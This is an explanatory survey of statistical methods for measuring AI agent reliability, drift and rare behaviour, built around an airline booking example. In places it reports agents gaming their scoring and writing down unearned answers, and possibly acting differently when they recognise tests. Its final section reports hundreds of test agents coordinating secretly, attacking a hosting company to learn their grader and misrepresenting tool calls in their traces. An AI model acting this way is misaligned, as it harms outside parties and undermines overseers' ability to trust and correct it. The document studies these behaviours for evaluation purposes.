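Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, used the OSWorld benchmark to study agents that operate a computer through its screen. GPT-5 in their harness solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten. On roughly four tasks in ten, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others, so a single run could have shown either result.

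They then changed the conditions to find out what made the agents unreliable. The table shows pass^3:

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 45% | 61% | 36% |
| Cosmetic changes to the environment in two of the three runs | 42% | 56% | 36% |
| Clearer instructions | 58% | 67% | 38% |
| Clearer instructions and a plan refined twice from earlier runs | 65% | 66% | 42% |
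| Up to five retries, with specific feedback on failures | 63% | 71% | 63% |

Of the three drops or near-ties in the cosmetic condition, only Claude's was statistically significant. In a separate test of three smaller models, removing randomness from the models' word choice raised pass^3 for two and lowered it for the third.

Clearer instructions helped, but the researchers wrote them using information from the benchmark's grading scripts, and the feedback also drew on the grading. A real customer can't provide instructions or feedback of this kind. The gains therefore don't predict how well an agent would perform in use, but they show that some apparent unreliability comes from the wording of the task. If a customer asks for "a flight on the 17th" and the test accepts only the cheapest one, an agent that sometimes books the fastest will look unreliable.

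### Consistency in the route and the cost

Two runs can both succeed and still differ in ways that matter to an auditor or a budget. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define four measures of consistency, each between 0 and 1. The first is

outcome consistency = the average over tasks of (2p − 1)²,

where p is the agent's success rate on a task. It is 1 if all runs of a task have the same outcome, including when they all fail, and 0 if half succeed. Four successes in five runs give 0.36.

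With few runs per task, this measure is too high on average. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but its expected score with five runs per task is 0.2, because on some tasks four or all five runs will have the same outcome by chance. Comparisons between agents are therefore safest when they have the same number of runs per task.

Two measures concern the trajectory. The earlier example of two booking runs illustrates how they differ. Each run has four calls, and the only difference between the runs is whether the agent cancels or books first.

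- **Distributional consistency** compares how often each type of action occurs. It is 1 minus the average Jensen-Shannon divergence between pairs of runs, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero when they are identical. The two runs contain the same actions, so they score 1.
- **Sequence consistency** compares the order. It is 1 minus the average edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence. Here two of four actions have to change, so the runs score 0.5.

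Resource consistency is exp(−CV), where CV is the standard deviation of resource use divided by its mean, averaged over resources such as time and money. If a booking costs $0.20 on average with a standard deviation of $0.05, the CV is 0.25 and the score is 0.78.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with five runs per task. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of research and file-handling tasks, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Outcome consistency was low to modest for all the models. Agents were much more consistent in which actions they took than in the order they took them in. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can do a task in more ways.

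Their results cover only one harness per benchmark. They also set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it, which may make agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best results. Consistency also has no value by itself, since an agent that cancels before booking in every run is consistent.

### Why ten runs of one task are not ten tasks

Differences between scores have two sources. Some tasks are harder than others, and the agent's results vary when it repeats a task. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks:

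ρ = between-task variance / (between-task variance + within-task variance).

It also equals the correlation between two runs of the same task.

In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempt 87 professional tasks five times each. The variance was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within them, so ρ was 0.143/0.183, or 0.78. The variation within tasks was concentrated in a few tasks, and the median task had a standard deviation between runs of only 0.007. But of the 24 tasks the agent passed at least once, it passed only 12 in all five runs.

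Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, found values of ρ from 0.304 to 0.774 on GAIA, depending on the model and task difficulty. They recommend reporting ρ as a measure of consistency, and trusting a gain in accuracy only if ρ also rises. This advice can mislead, because ρ also depends on how much the agent's success rate varies between tasks. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time on every task is very dependable, but its ρ is zero because its success rate is the same on all of them.

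The correlation is more useful for working out how much information a set of runs contains. With n tasks and T runs of each, the variance of the average is

between-task variance / n + within-task variance / (nT).

More runs per task shrink only the second term. Dividing the whole expression by the variance we would get from nT runs on different tasks gives the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (T − 1)ρ.

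For 50 tasks with ten runs each and a correlation of 0.78 between runs of the same task, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.78 = 8.02. The 500 runs then contain about as much information about new tasks as 62 runs (500/8.02), each on a different task.

The 0.78 describes how one model scored on one benchmark, and it is an assumption that early cancellation or any other behaviour would have a similar correlation. The table shows how much depends on it:

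| Correlation between runs of a task | 50 tasks, 10 runs each | 250 tasks, 2 runs each | 500 tasks, 1 run each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 0.1 | 263 | 455 | 500 |
| 0.3 | 135 | 385 | 500 |
| 0.78 | 62 | 281 | 500 |

The airline can roughly estimate the correlation from its own data. If it ran 50 tasks ten times each and all 20 early cancellations occurred in two tasks, the correlation would be 1. If they were spread over 20 tasks, one in each, it would be close to zero.

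The calculation assumes that the airline wants to know about bookings in general. Suppose the agent repeats a search unnecessarily in 20% of the 500 runs, again with a correlation of 0.78. The margin of error is then about 10 percentage points. If the airline cares only about those 50 tasks, the differences between them no longer add uncertainty, and the margin is about 1.6 points. Treating all 500 runs as independent gives 3.5 points, which is wrong for both questions. Mustahsan and colleagues include the formula for independent runs in their recommendations, although their own breakdown of the variance shows why it fails for new tasks.

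To estimate an average from a fixed number of runs, it is therefore best to use as many tasks as possible. In an example by Mustahsan and colleagues, 100 tasks with four runs each had a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 runs each. Repeated runs are still needed to measure consistency and to compare the agent's successes and failures on the same task.

Estimates of consistency are uncertain too. Sediqin and colleagues counted a task as unstable if its scores from five runs did not all fall in the same band (pass, partial or fail). Of the 87 tasks, 25.3% were unstable. In a second set of runs by the same agent on 50 of those tasks, 46.0% were unstable. Five runs are evidently too few to classify a task reliably.

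### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

So far, we have assumed that we know which runs show the behaviour. In practice, a judge usually decides, and its mistakes can affect the estimate more than the number of runs does.

A judge's sensitivity, or recall, is the share of runs with the behaviour that it flags, and its specificity is the share of runs without the behaviour that it leaves unflagged. Suppose an agent charges the wrong card in 2% of runs, and a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%. In 10,000 runs:

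| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong card | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Right card | 294 | 9,506 | 9,800 |
| Total | 474 | 9,526 | 10,000 |

The judge flags 4.74% of runs, more than twice the true rate, and only 38% of its flags are correct. This happens because the agent charges the right card in most runs, so wrongly flagging even 3% of those produces more flags than the real cases do.

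If we know the judge's error rates, we can recover the true prevalence p from the share of flagged runs q:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, this is (0.0474 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0174/0.87 = 2%. Epidemiologists have used this correction for imperfect medical tests since 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models and shows that the uncorrected share is too high for rare behaviours and too low for common ones. For this judge, the uncorrected share goes from too high to too low at a prevalence of about 23%.

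The correction can only be as accurate as our estimates of the judge's error rates. If the true specificity were 96% and we assumed 97%, we would estimate a prevalence of 3.1% instead of 2%. If the true specificity were 98%, we would estimate 0.9%. The estimate would be negative if the judge flagged fewer than 3% of runs.

People have to read a sample of runs to measure the error rates, and the confidence interval should include the uncertainty from this step. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected estimate as

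[ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + p² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁ ] / (sens + spec − 1)²,

where n is the number of runs the judge reads, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of human-labelled runs without and with the behaviour. Suppose people label 500 runs without a wrong charge and 50 with one. The margin of error is then about 1.8 percentage points, almost as large as the 2% estimate itself. Having the judge read a million more runs would hardly help, since most of the uncertainty comes from the 500 labelled runs. Labelling 5,000 runs without the behaviour would reduce the margin to about 0.7 points.

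Finding enough real cases to measure sensitivity is also difficult. In the example, the 9,526 unflagged runs contain only 20 wrong charges, so a random sample of 100 would probably include none. Researchers can insert artificial cases instead, but these may be easier or harder for the judge to detect than real ones. A single figure for sensitivity can also hide large differences between types of inserted case. Sediqin and colleagues tested their check for unearned answers by inserting the correct answer into runs. The check flagged 36 of 38 runs where nothing the agent had executed or read contained the answer, but only 2 of 45 where code written for the purpose had produced it.

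Comparing two agents is riskier still. Lee and colleagues point out that one set of labels can be used for many agents, provided the judge's mistakes depend only on whether the behaviour is present. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tests a case where this condition fails. On a set of biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting the verdicts with the same error rates for both models increased Gemma's apparent deficit to 33.0 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

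A different correction did better. It starts from human labels for the model's own answers and uses the judge only to adjust them:

estimate = human rate in the labelled runs + λ × (judge's rate in the other runs − judge's rate in the labelled runs).

The weight λ falls towards zero when the judge is uninformative, so the estimate then relies almost entirely on the human labels. In the card example, λ would be about 0.38. If people found wrong charges in 2.5% of the labelled runs, and the judge flagged 5.5% of the labelled runs and 4.74% of the unlabelled ones, the estimate would be 2.2%. In the biology comparison, this method correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

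These were question-answering models, and the judges were poor at this task, so the errors may be smaller when judges score agents against a clear rubric. But an agent that writes long, confident reports might easily mislead a judge more often than one that writes short ones, so labelling a separate sample for each agent seems sensible. Fiedler also recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, explaining which sources of uncertainty the final interval covers, and weakening the claim when the judge performs poorly.

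### When no run shows the behaviour

If none of 500 runs shows a behaviour, the observed rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. The 95% upper bound is the highest rate p at which there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no cases in n independent runs:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

For 500 runs, the bound is 0.6%. An airline that handles 100,000 bookings monthly could still have up to 600 cases each month. If the judge detects only 90% of cases, the bound rises to about 0.67%.

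This holds only if the runs are independent. If the 500 runs are ten attempts at each of 50 tasks, and the behaviour either always or never occurs on a given task, we have effectively seen only 50 cases. The upper bound for new tasks is then about 6%.

To show that a behaviour occurs in fewer than one in 100,000 runs, we would need about 300,000 independent runs in which it never occurs. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn about rare behaviour from fewer samples.

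One of these is importance sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a version that alters a model's activations so that it produces harmful outputs more often. It then weights each output by how much less likely the original model was to produce it:

estimated rate = the average of [1 if harmful, otherwise 0] × P_original(output) / P_altered(output).

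For example, if half of the altered model's outputs are harmful and those outputs are on average 5,000 times less likely under the original model (an average weight of 0.0002), the estimated rate is 0.01%.

The altered model has to produce all the important kinds of harmful output. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that if the altered model rarely produces a kind that the original model does, a few outputs can receive enormous weights and make the estimate useless. If none of those outputs appears in the sample, the estimate will be too low, and the error can't be detected from the sample.

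Long agent runs would make this harder. The environment's probabilities cancel because the tools respond to both models in the same way, but the probability ratios for the agent's actions multiply from step to step. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 60 steps becomes about 300 for the whole run. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate instead in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They observe that the risk often comes from a few prompts that are especially likely to produce the behaviour. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability p that it produces the behaviour, either by repeated sampling or by calculating the probability of a particular harmful text. They then examine how the highest values of p grow with the number of prompts.

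Suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 has a probability of 0.1% and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a probability of 1%. On the scale −ln p, these probabilities are 6.9 and 4.6, so the value fell by a third when the number of prompts increased tenfold. If each further tenfold increase has the same effect, the most dangerous prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of about 4.6%, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about 13%. The actual method fits a line to the ten highest values on a related scale.

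Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a behaviour among 90,000 prompts. When the prompts requested dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the prompt-set sizes they tried, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

A factor of ten may be good enough to decide whether a risk needs attention, but it is a wide margin. The method assumes that the pattern in the ten highest values continues, and that test prompts come from the same distribution as real ones. If early cancellation occurs mainly when an airport closes, and no test task includes a closure, the highest test values give no indication of it.

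### What counts as a case

A precise estimate can still depend heavily on a definition. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated.

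The results of Sediqin and colleagues for the same model show how such differences arise. They examined 97 of its runs, 21 of which had passed. In 49 of the 97 runs, including 10 of the passes, they concluded that the model had not earned its answer, for instance because it had written down a required value without calculating it. There are at least three ways to calculate its success rate:

| Treatment of the unearned answers | Success rate |
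|---|---|
| Accept the recorded scores | 21 of 97 (22%) |
| Count them as failures | 11 of 97 (11%) |
| Leave those runs out | 11 of 48 (23%) |

The second rate is the most useful to someone who needs the work done properly. The third is less neutral than it sounds, because it leaves out half of the runs and there is no reason to think the model would have done equally well on those tasks if it had worked honestly. Sediqin and colleagues checked all 49 cases by hand, but they don't claim the model intended to cheat.

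Errors in a benchmark's tasks and answer key also affect these estimates. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. On the full set, an agent can follow the airline's rules and still fail. This adds another source of error to results from the full set, including those from the small samples that Chaduvula and colleagues used.

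An agent may also behave differently if it recognises that it is in a test. Suppose it recognises 30% of the airline's test runs as artificial and never cancels too early in those. If it cancels too early in 4% of all test runs, its rate in the runs it treats as real is about 5.7%. More test runs would make the 4% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 5.7%.

The airline could search the agent's reasoning for remarks about being tested, but an agent can recognise a test without mentioning it. The airline could also make the tests more realistic, for example by using customer messages and fares from real bookings. The most direct check is to apply the same rubric to a sample of real runs. If the rates differ, the airline would first have to rule out a change in what customers ask for.

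## Behaviour over time and in real use

Suppose the airline applies its rubric to real bookings and finds early cancellation in 4% of runs in March and 6% in June. The airline may have installed a new model, or the agent may keep notes that influence later runs. Runs may also have grown longer, with more cancellations near the end. Or the agent may behave exactly as before while customers ask for different things.

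Researchers call a change in behaviour over time drift. It can happen on three time scales, each of which needs its own comparison:

| Time scale | What we compare | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Within a run | Early and late steps | The goal, the tools and the set of runs we observe at both points |
| Between runs that share memory | Runs of the same tasks with different stored memories | The model, the harness and the tasks |
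| Between versions over months | The old and new model, or the old and new harness | The tasks, the limits, the judge and every part of the agent that didn't change |

### Keeping to a goal

Most experiments on drift within a run test whether an agent keeps to the goal in its instructions. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had language models manage the portfolio of a fictional investment fund. The instructions set one goal, either maximising profits or minimising carbon emissions. The available stocks fell into two groups, so an agent couldn't serve both goals with the same money. For 30 steps, each representing a quarter of a year, the agent received news articles and emails that pressed it towards the other goal but never ordered it to switch.

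They compared each run with one that had no such pressure:

drift through actions = share of the budget invested according to the goal without pressure − share with pressure.

If an agent puts 80% of its budget into the right stocks without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2. Negative results count as zero, so chance variation alone can produce a positive average score. For example, if pressure has no effect on an agent, but the share it puts into the right stocks happens to be 10 percentage points above the comparison run half the time and 10 points below it the other half, its average score would be 0.05. Very small scores are therefore weak evidence of drift.

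Arike and colleagues tested four models, now old, with 20 random seeds. When the instructions simply stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for making a profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for cutting emissions. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift.

A harder version told the agent to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this almost perfectly even after 64 steps of pursuing profit, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16. Agents failed more often by keeping stocks they had bought in the temporary phase than by buying new ones of the wrong kind, so measuring only new purchases would have missed much of the drift.

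Arike and colleagues then tested whether the drift came from the distance between the instructions and the agent's decisions. They replaced the temporary phase with an equally long message that repeated a single token (a word or part of a word). Drift mostly fell, so distance alone doesn't explain it. In another test, they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings. Drift scores rose with the number of these replies, which suggests that agents imitate what they appear to have done before. But an agent that imitates random strings can't call its tools, and this counts as maximum drift even though the agent isn't pursuing the other goal. Most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

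Their score accumulates over the whole evaluation, so it responds slowly. With equal budgets at every step, an agent that follows its goal for 20 steps and abandons it completely for the last 10 would score only 0.33. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, therefore measure the state of the portfolio at each step:

drift at step t = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total budget.

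If the agent has invested everything, this equals the share of money in the wrong stocks, and it can return to zero if the agent corrects itself.

Menon and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with ten seeds and more explicit instructions. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of the newer models drifted over 30 steps of pressure, but GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, still did.

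Some apparent drift comes from unclear instructions. Menon and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini consistently followed its goal after taking over a drifting run when the instructions explicitly said that the budget included stocks the fund already held. When they left out this requirement, it no longer followed the goal perfectly. The agent may have followed its goal as it understood it, so a change in behaviour doesn't always mean that the agent's goal has changed.

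Both studies use simulations in which one choice is clearly right and the pressure is unusually persistent. A booking agent's goals are less clear. For example, a customer may ask for the cheapest flight and later mention a meeting at noon. An agent that then books a more expensive early flight has responded sensibly to new information.

### Do long runs fail less consistently?

An agent may keep to its goal and still make errors. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether an agent's errors are the same each time it repeats a task. They divide error into bias, the part that recurs in every attempt, and variance, the part that changes between attempts:

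error = bias² + variance.

They call the share of error due to variance *error-incoherence*. For agents, they used the software tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with 30 runs per task for each model, and recorded which automated tests the agent's code passed. If the code passes a test with probability p, then

1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p),

where the terms are the error, the squared bias and the variance. Over many tests,

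error-incoherence = Σ p(1 − p) / Σ (1 − p).

Two booking agents might each fail 20% of the time on a set of ten bookings. One always fails the same two bookings, so its error-incoherence is 0. The other fails each booking in 20% of attempts, so its error-incoherence is 0.8. Retrying a failed booking would often help the second agent's customers but never the first's.

For a single test, the formula reduces to the pass rate, p, so an agent that passes 99% of the time has an error-incoherence of 0.99. A high value describes the type of error that remains and doesn't mean that the agent is erratic overall.

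Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence was higher on software tasks that took more actions on average, for all three models (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini). Longer tasks are usually harder, so the researchers also split the runs of each task at the median number of actions. The longer runs again had higher error-incoherence, although the longer and shorter runs had similar average scores. So in the longer runs, a larger share of the failures were on tests that the agent sometimes passed rather than always failed.

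This comparison holds the task fixed, but the researchers didn't choose which runs would be long, and an agent may take more actions because something has already gone wrong. When the researchers directly increased the reasoning allowed on science questions, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Length may therefore be more a sign of trouble than a cause of it, at least for questions without tools. The main measurements also use only the final results of runs, so they don't show how consistency changes from step to step.

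In a separate experiment that followed individual steps, Hägele and colleagues trained models to imitate a mathematical procedure that moves towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Error-incoherence rose as the models took more steps. Larger models got closer to the lowest point, but variance fell more slowly with size than bias did. The experiment cleanly demonstrates that small deviations can accumulate, though the models were tiny and had no tools.

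Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their results support this only in part. They used tasks with clear targets, where they believe training had not rewarded a wrong goal to any meaningful degree. Failures that look inconsistent can also serve the same goal. A booking agent that always tries to finish quickly might skip the customer's consent in one run and the fare check in another.

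### Runs that last are a selected group

The airline might compare early and late steps across all its runs and find that the agent repeats searches more often after step 20. In this constructed example, no run changes at all:

| Runs | Share of steps that repeat a search, up to step 20 | After step 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 800 easy bookings | 5% | All have finished |
| 200 hard bookings | 20% | 20% |
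| All runs still in progress | 8% | 20% |

The overall rate rises from 8% to 20% because only hard bookings last beyond step 20. Selection can also hide a problem. If the airline's staff take over whenever the agent charges the wrong card, the runs that continue will contain few wrong charges, and the agent will appear to become more careful.

Comparing early and late steps within the 200 long runs removes this error, but the result then applies only to bookings that take that long. The trading simulations avoid the error by giving every run the same number of steps. But Arike and colleagues used prompts and resampling to ensure that agents ended the temporary phase with over 95% of their portfolio in the stocks it called for. Their later results therefore describe agents that had carried out the temporary goal well.

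### What one run passes on to the next

Some harnesses let an agent store notes and read them in later runs. Suppose a new booking fails because of a temporary fault, and the agent writes, "Cancel the old ticket first, or the system rejects the new one." In later runs, the agent reads the note and cancels the old ticket before booking the new one. The note is a sensible explanation for the early cancellation in each of these runs, but the behaviour began in a run that may have ended weeks earlier.

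To measure the effect of memory, the airline could save copies of the agent's memory on different dates. It would then run the same 200 bookings with an empty memory, with the copy from before the note and with the copy from after it. It would have to reset the memory to its starting state before every run, because otherwise notes from one test run would carry over to the next.

This would measure the effect of one particular memory. To measure how often the agent writes harmful notes, the airline would need to start many separate agents with empty memories and let each build its own. Even 500 runs that share a memory provide only one history, much as repeated runs of one task provide only one task.

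Menon and colleagues took a 30-step trading run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted from its goal of maximising profit, and had newer models continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had kept to the goal in their own runs, mostly drifted further. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning usually appeared to recognise the right goal but didn't pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini were consistently reliable.

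In a variant where the inherited run contained a 32-step temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. Most other models invested new money correctly but failed to sell the stocks they had inherited. The score counts those holdings as drift at every step, so it reflects both the earlier agent's decisions and the later agent's failure to reverse them. A booking agent would show the same pattern if it made every new booking correctly but left a predecessor's mistaken reservation in place.

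An agent's own history can have a similar effect. Menon and colleagues let a model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the original instructions to require lower emissions without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch to the new goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably, and Claude usually did with extended reasoning. An airline that updates its rules but keeps an agent's old conversations might have the same problem.

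The main takeover experiment used one selected GPT-4o mini run, so it doesn't show how often agents would inherit drift from a typical run. The results also depended on the setting. When agents instead had to put insured patients first in a simulated emergency room, most recovered completely after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Menon and colleagues suggest this is because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, but they tested the emergency room with only five seeds and didn't isolate the reason.

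### Changes in tasks that look like changes in behaviour

As with early cancellation, an overall rate depends on the mix of tasks, and the mix can change over several months. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 10% of coding runs and 2% of search runs. With equal numbers of both, the overall rate is 6%. If coding grows to 80% of runs, the rate becomes

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%,

although the agent hasn't changed.

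We can separate the two kinds of change. Let w be the share of runs in a category and r the rate of the behaviour in that category, with 0 for the earlier period and 1 for the later one. The change in the overall rate R is

R₁ − R₀ = Σ (w₁ − w₀) × (r₀ + r₁)/2 + Σ (r₁ − r₀) × (w₀ + w₁)/2.

The sum containing (w₁ − w₀) is the effect of the mix, and the sum containing (r₁ − r₀) is the effect of the rates. Demographers use the same calculation to compare death rates in populations with different age mixes. In the example, the effect of the mix is 0.3 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 2.4 percentage points, and the effect of the rates is zero.

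The effects can also point in opposite directions. Suppose a new model reduces the behaviour in both categories while coding grows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that are coding | 50% | 80% |
| Rate in coding runs | 10% | 8% |
| Rate in search runs | 2% | 1% |
| Overall rate | 6% | 6.6% |

The change in mix adds 2.25 percentage points and the lower rates subtract 1.65, which leaves an increase of 0.6. The overall rate alone would make the new model look worse, although it was better at both kinds of task.

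The result depends on how tasks are categorised. If people start giving the agent harder coding tasks, putting all coding tasks in one category will make the resulting failures look like a change in the agent. This is likely when a model improves, because users may try more ambitious work. Finer categories help, but each contains fewer runs, so its rate is less certain. A kind of task that appears only in the later period has no earlier rate to compare with.

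The airline can avoid much of this with a direct test. It can keep a fixed set of bookings and run the old and new models on them in the same week, with the same harness and judge. To test a new harness, it would keep the model fixed instead. The fixed set will gradually stop resembling current requests, so the airline still needs to sample real runs. It should also record the exact model version used in every run, since an update alone can change behaviour, as it did in Allouah and colleagues' mock shop.

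### Agents in use

Of the public studies used here, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the most detailed on deployed agents. It examines complete sessions from the coding agent Claude Code, nearly all of which are about software. It also uses data from Anthropic's public API, through which other companies build their own agents on Claude. The API data cover many more uses, but Anthropic can't reliably link separate requests into runs, so it analysed 998,481 individual tool calls.

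Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median was about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

The increase was smooth and didn't jump when new models came out, so Anthropic suggests that better models are not the only cause. Users may have come to trust the agent more or given it more ambitious tasks, and the product also improved. From mid-January, the longest stretches became somewhat shorter. Anthropic's possible explanations include a doubling of the number of users and a return from holiday projects to more limited work tasks. Both are changes in who uses the agent and for what, and the study doesn't separate their effects from those of changes in the agent. A small group of users can also move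 a percentile this extreme while almost everyone else's experience stays the same.

People who had reached 750 sessions let the agent act without requiring approval for each action in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% among people with fewer than 50. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

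Selection may explain part of the difference in approvals. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so someone would have needed about five sessions a day to reach 750 by the study's publication in February. Such heavy users may have preferred to let the agent work independently from the start. One could check this by looking at their first 50 sessions.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also asked questions more often than users interrupted it. This is encouraging for oversight, but the study didn't establish whether the agent asked at the right moments.

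In the API sample, nearly half the tool calls were for software engineering. About 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude classified the calls. Manual checks on internal data found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the estimates of human involvement as upper bounds.

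Counting calls instead of runs also gives more weight to runs that make many calls. Suppose 100 booking runs make ten calls each and 100 coding runs make 200 each. Coding accounts for half the runs but 95% of the calls. Software engineering could therefore account for well under half of the runs behind Anthropic's sample.

We also can't tell from isolated calls how many runs include an irreversible action. If every run had 50 calls, the 0.8% of calls that are irreversible would average 0.4 per run. That average could come from 0.8% of runs in which all 50 calls are irreversible, or from 40% of runs with one irreversible call each. An airline deciding whether to require approval would want to know which is the case.

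In a later report on who uses Claude Code and how, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. That is fewer than two sessions per person on average, so the sample is better suited to comparing people than to following how one person's use changes.

A developer's logs leave out much of what happens around the agent. They may show a call that sends a refund but not the employee who reviews it afterwards, or a financial trade but not whether it was real or part of a test. Anthropic believes many of the riskiest actions in its sample were security evaluations. Its logs also don't cover agents built on other companies' models.

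### When runs influence one another

So far, we have treated each run as having its own causes, apart from shared tasks or memory. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack.

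Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. The analysis combined several steps:

1. They reassembled about 1.2 million entries from the board into roughly 63,000 messages and 6,000 files.
2. They matched messages with the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them.
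3. They reconstructed when each action took place, because the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. They checked the method against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI retrieved exact times.
4. They used AI agents to classify messages, search the transcripts and follow assignments between agents.
5. They read selected passages themselves and tried to check the AI agents' work.

Connecting the records revealed how the agents had divided up the work. One agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of them on to other agents. In a random sample of 30 runs, METR found nine that had at some point received work originating with this agent. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. A recipient's own trace might contain only the last request in the chain.

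Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results could help other agents. In a single trace, such an experiment might look like a mistake. The messages show why an agent agreed to it, and the other agents' traces show which of them used the result.

The agents shared the aim of tricking the program that scored them, and METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how that program worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. This helps explain why a single agent might look for a way to cheat, but not why hundreds moved on to the same target within hours.

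The participation rate depends on which agents are counted. The 700 agents that took part were at most a few percent of the tens of thousands OpenAI launched in these tests, but about 58% of those that used the message board. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined.

None of these figures is the probability that an agent would join an attack on its own, because each agent's decision depended partly on what the others had written. For the same reason, the 1,200 runs are closer to one case than to 1,200 independent ones. Researchers would need many separate groups of agents to estimate how often such groups form. They could test the effect of communication in a secure simulation by letting some groups exchange messages and keeping others isolated.

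To estimate how much was missing from the records, METR took 100 random messages from the board and searched for the actions that had written them. It estimated that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. But parts of many transcripts were missing, so the recorded actions covered only a little over 90% of activity on the board.

At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, also contained tool calls that an agent had deliberately misrepresented. METR found only small, obvious tests of this kind, but its search missed at least one known case, and more skilful deception would have been harder to detect. Work on explaining traces usually assumes that a record may be incomplete, but here agents had altered some of the traces meant to explain their behaviour.

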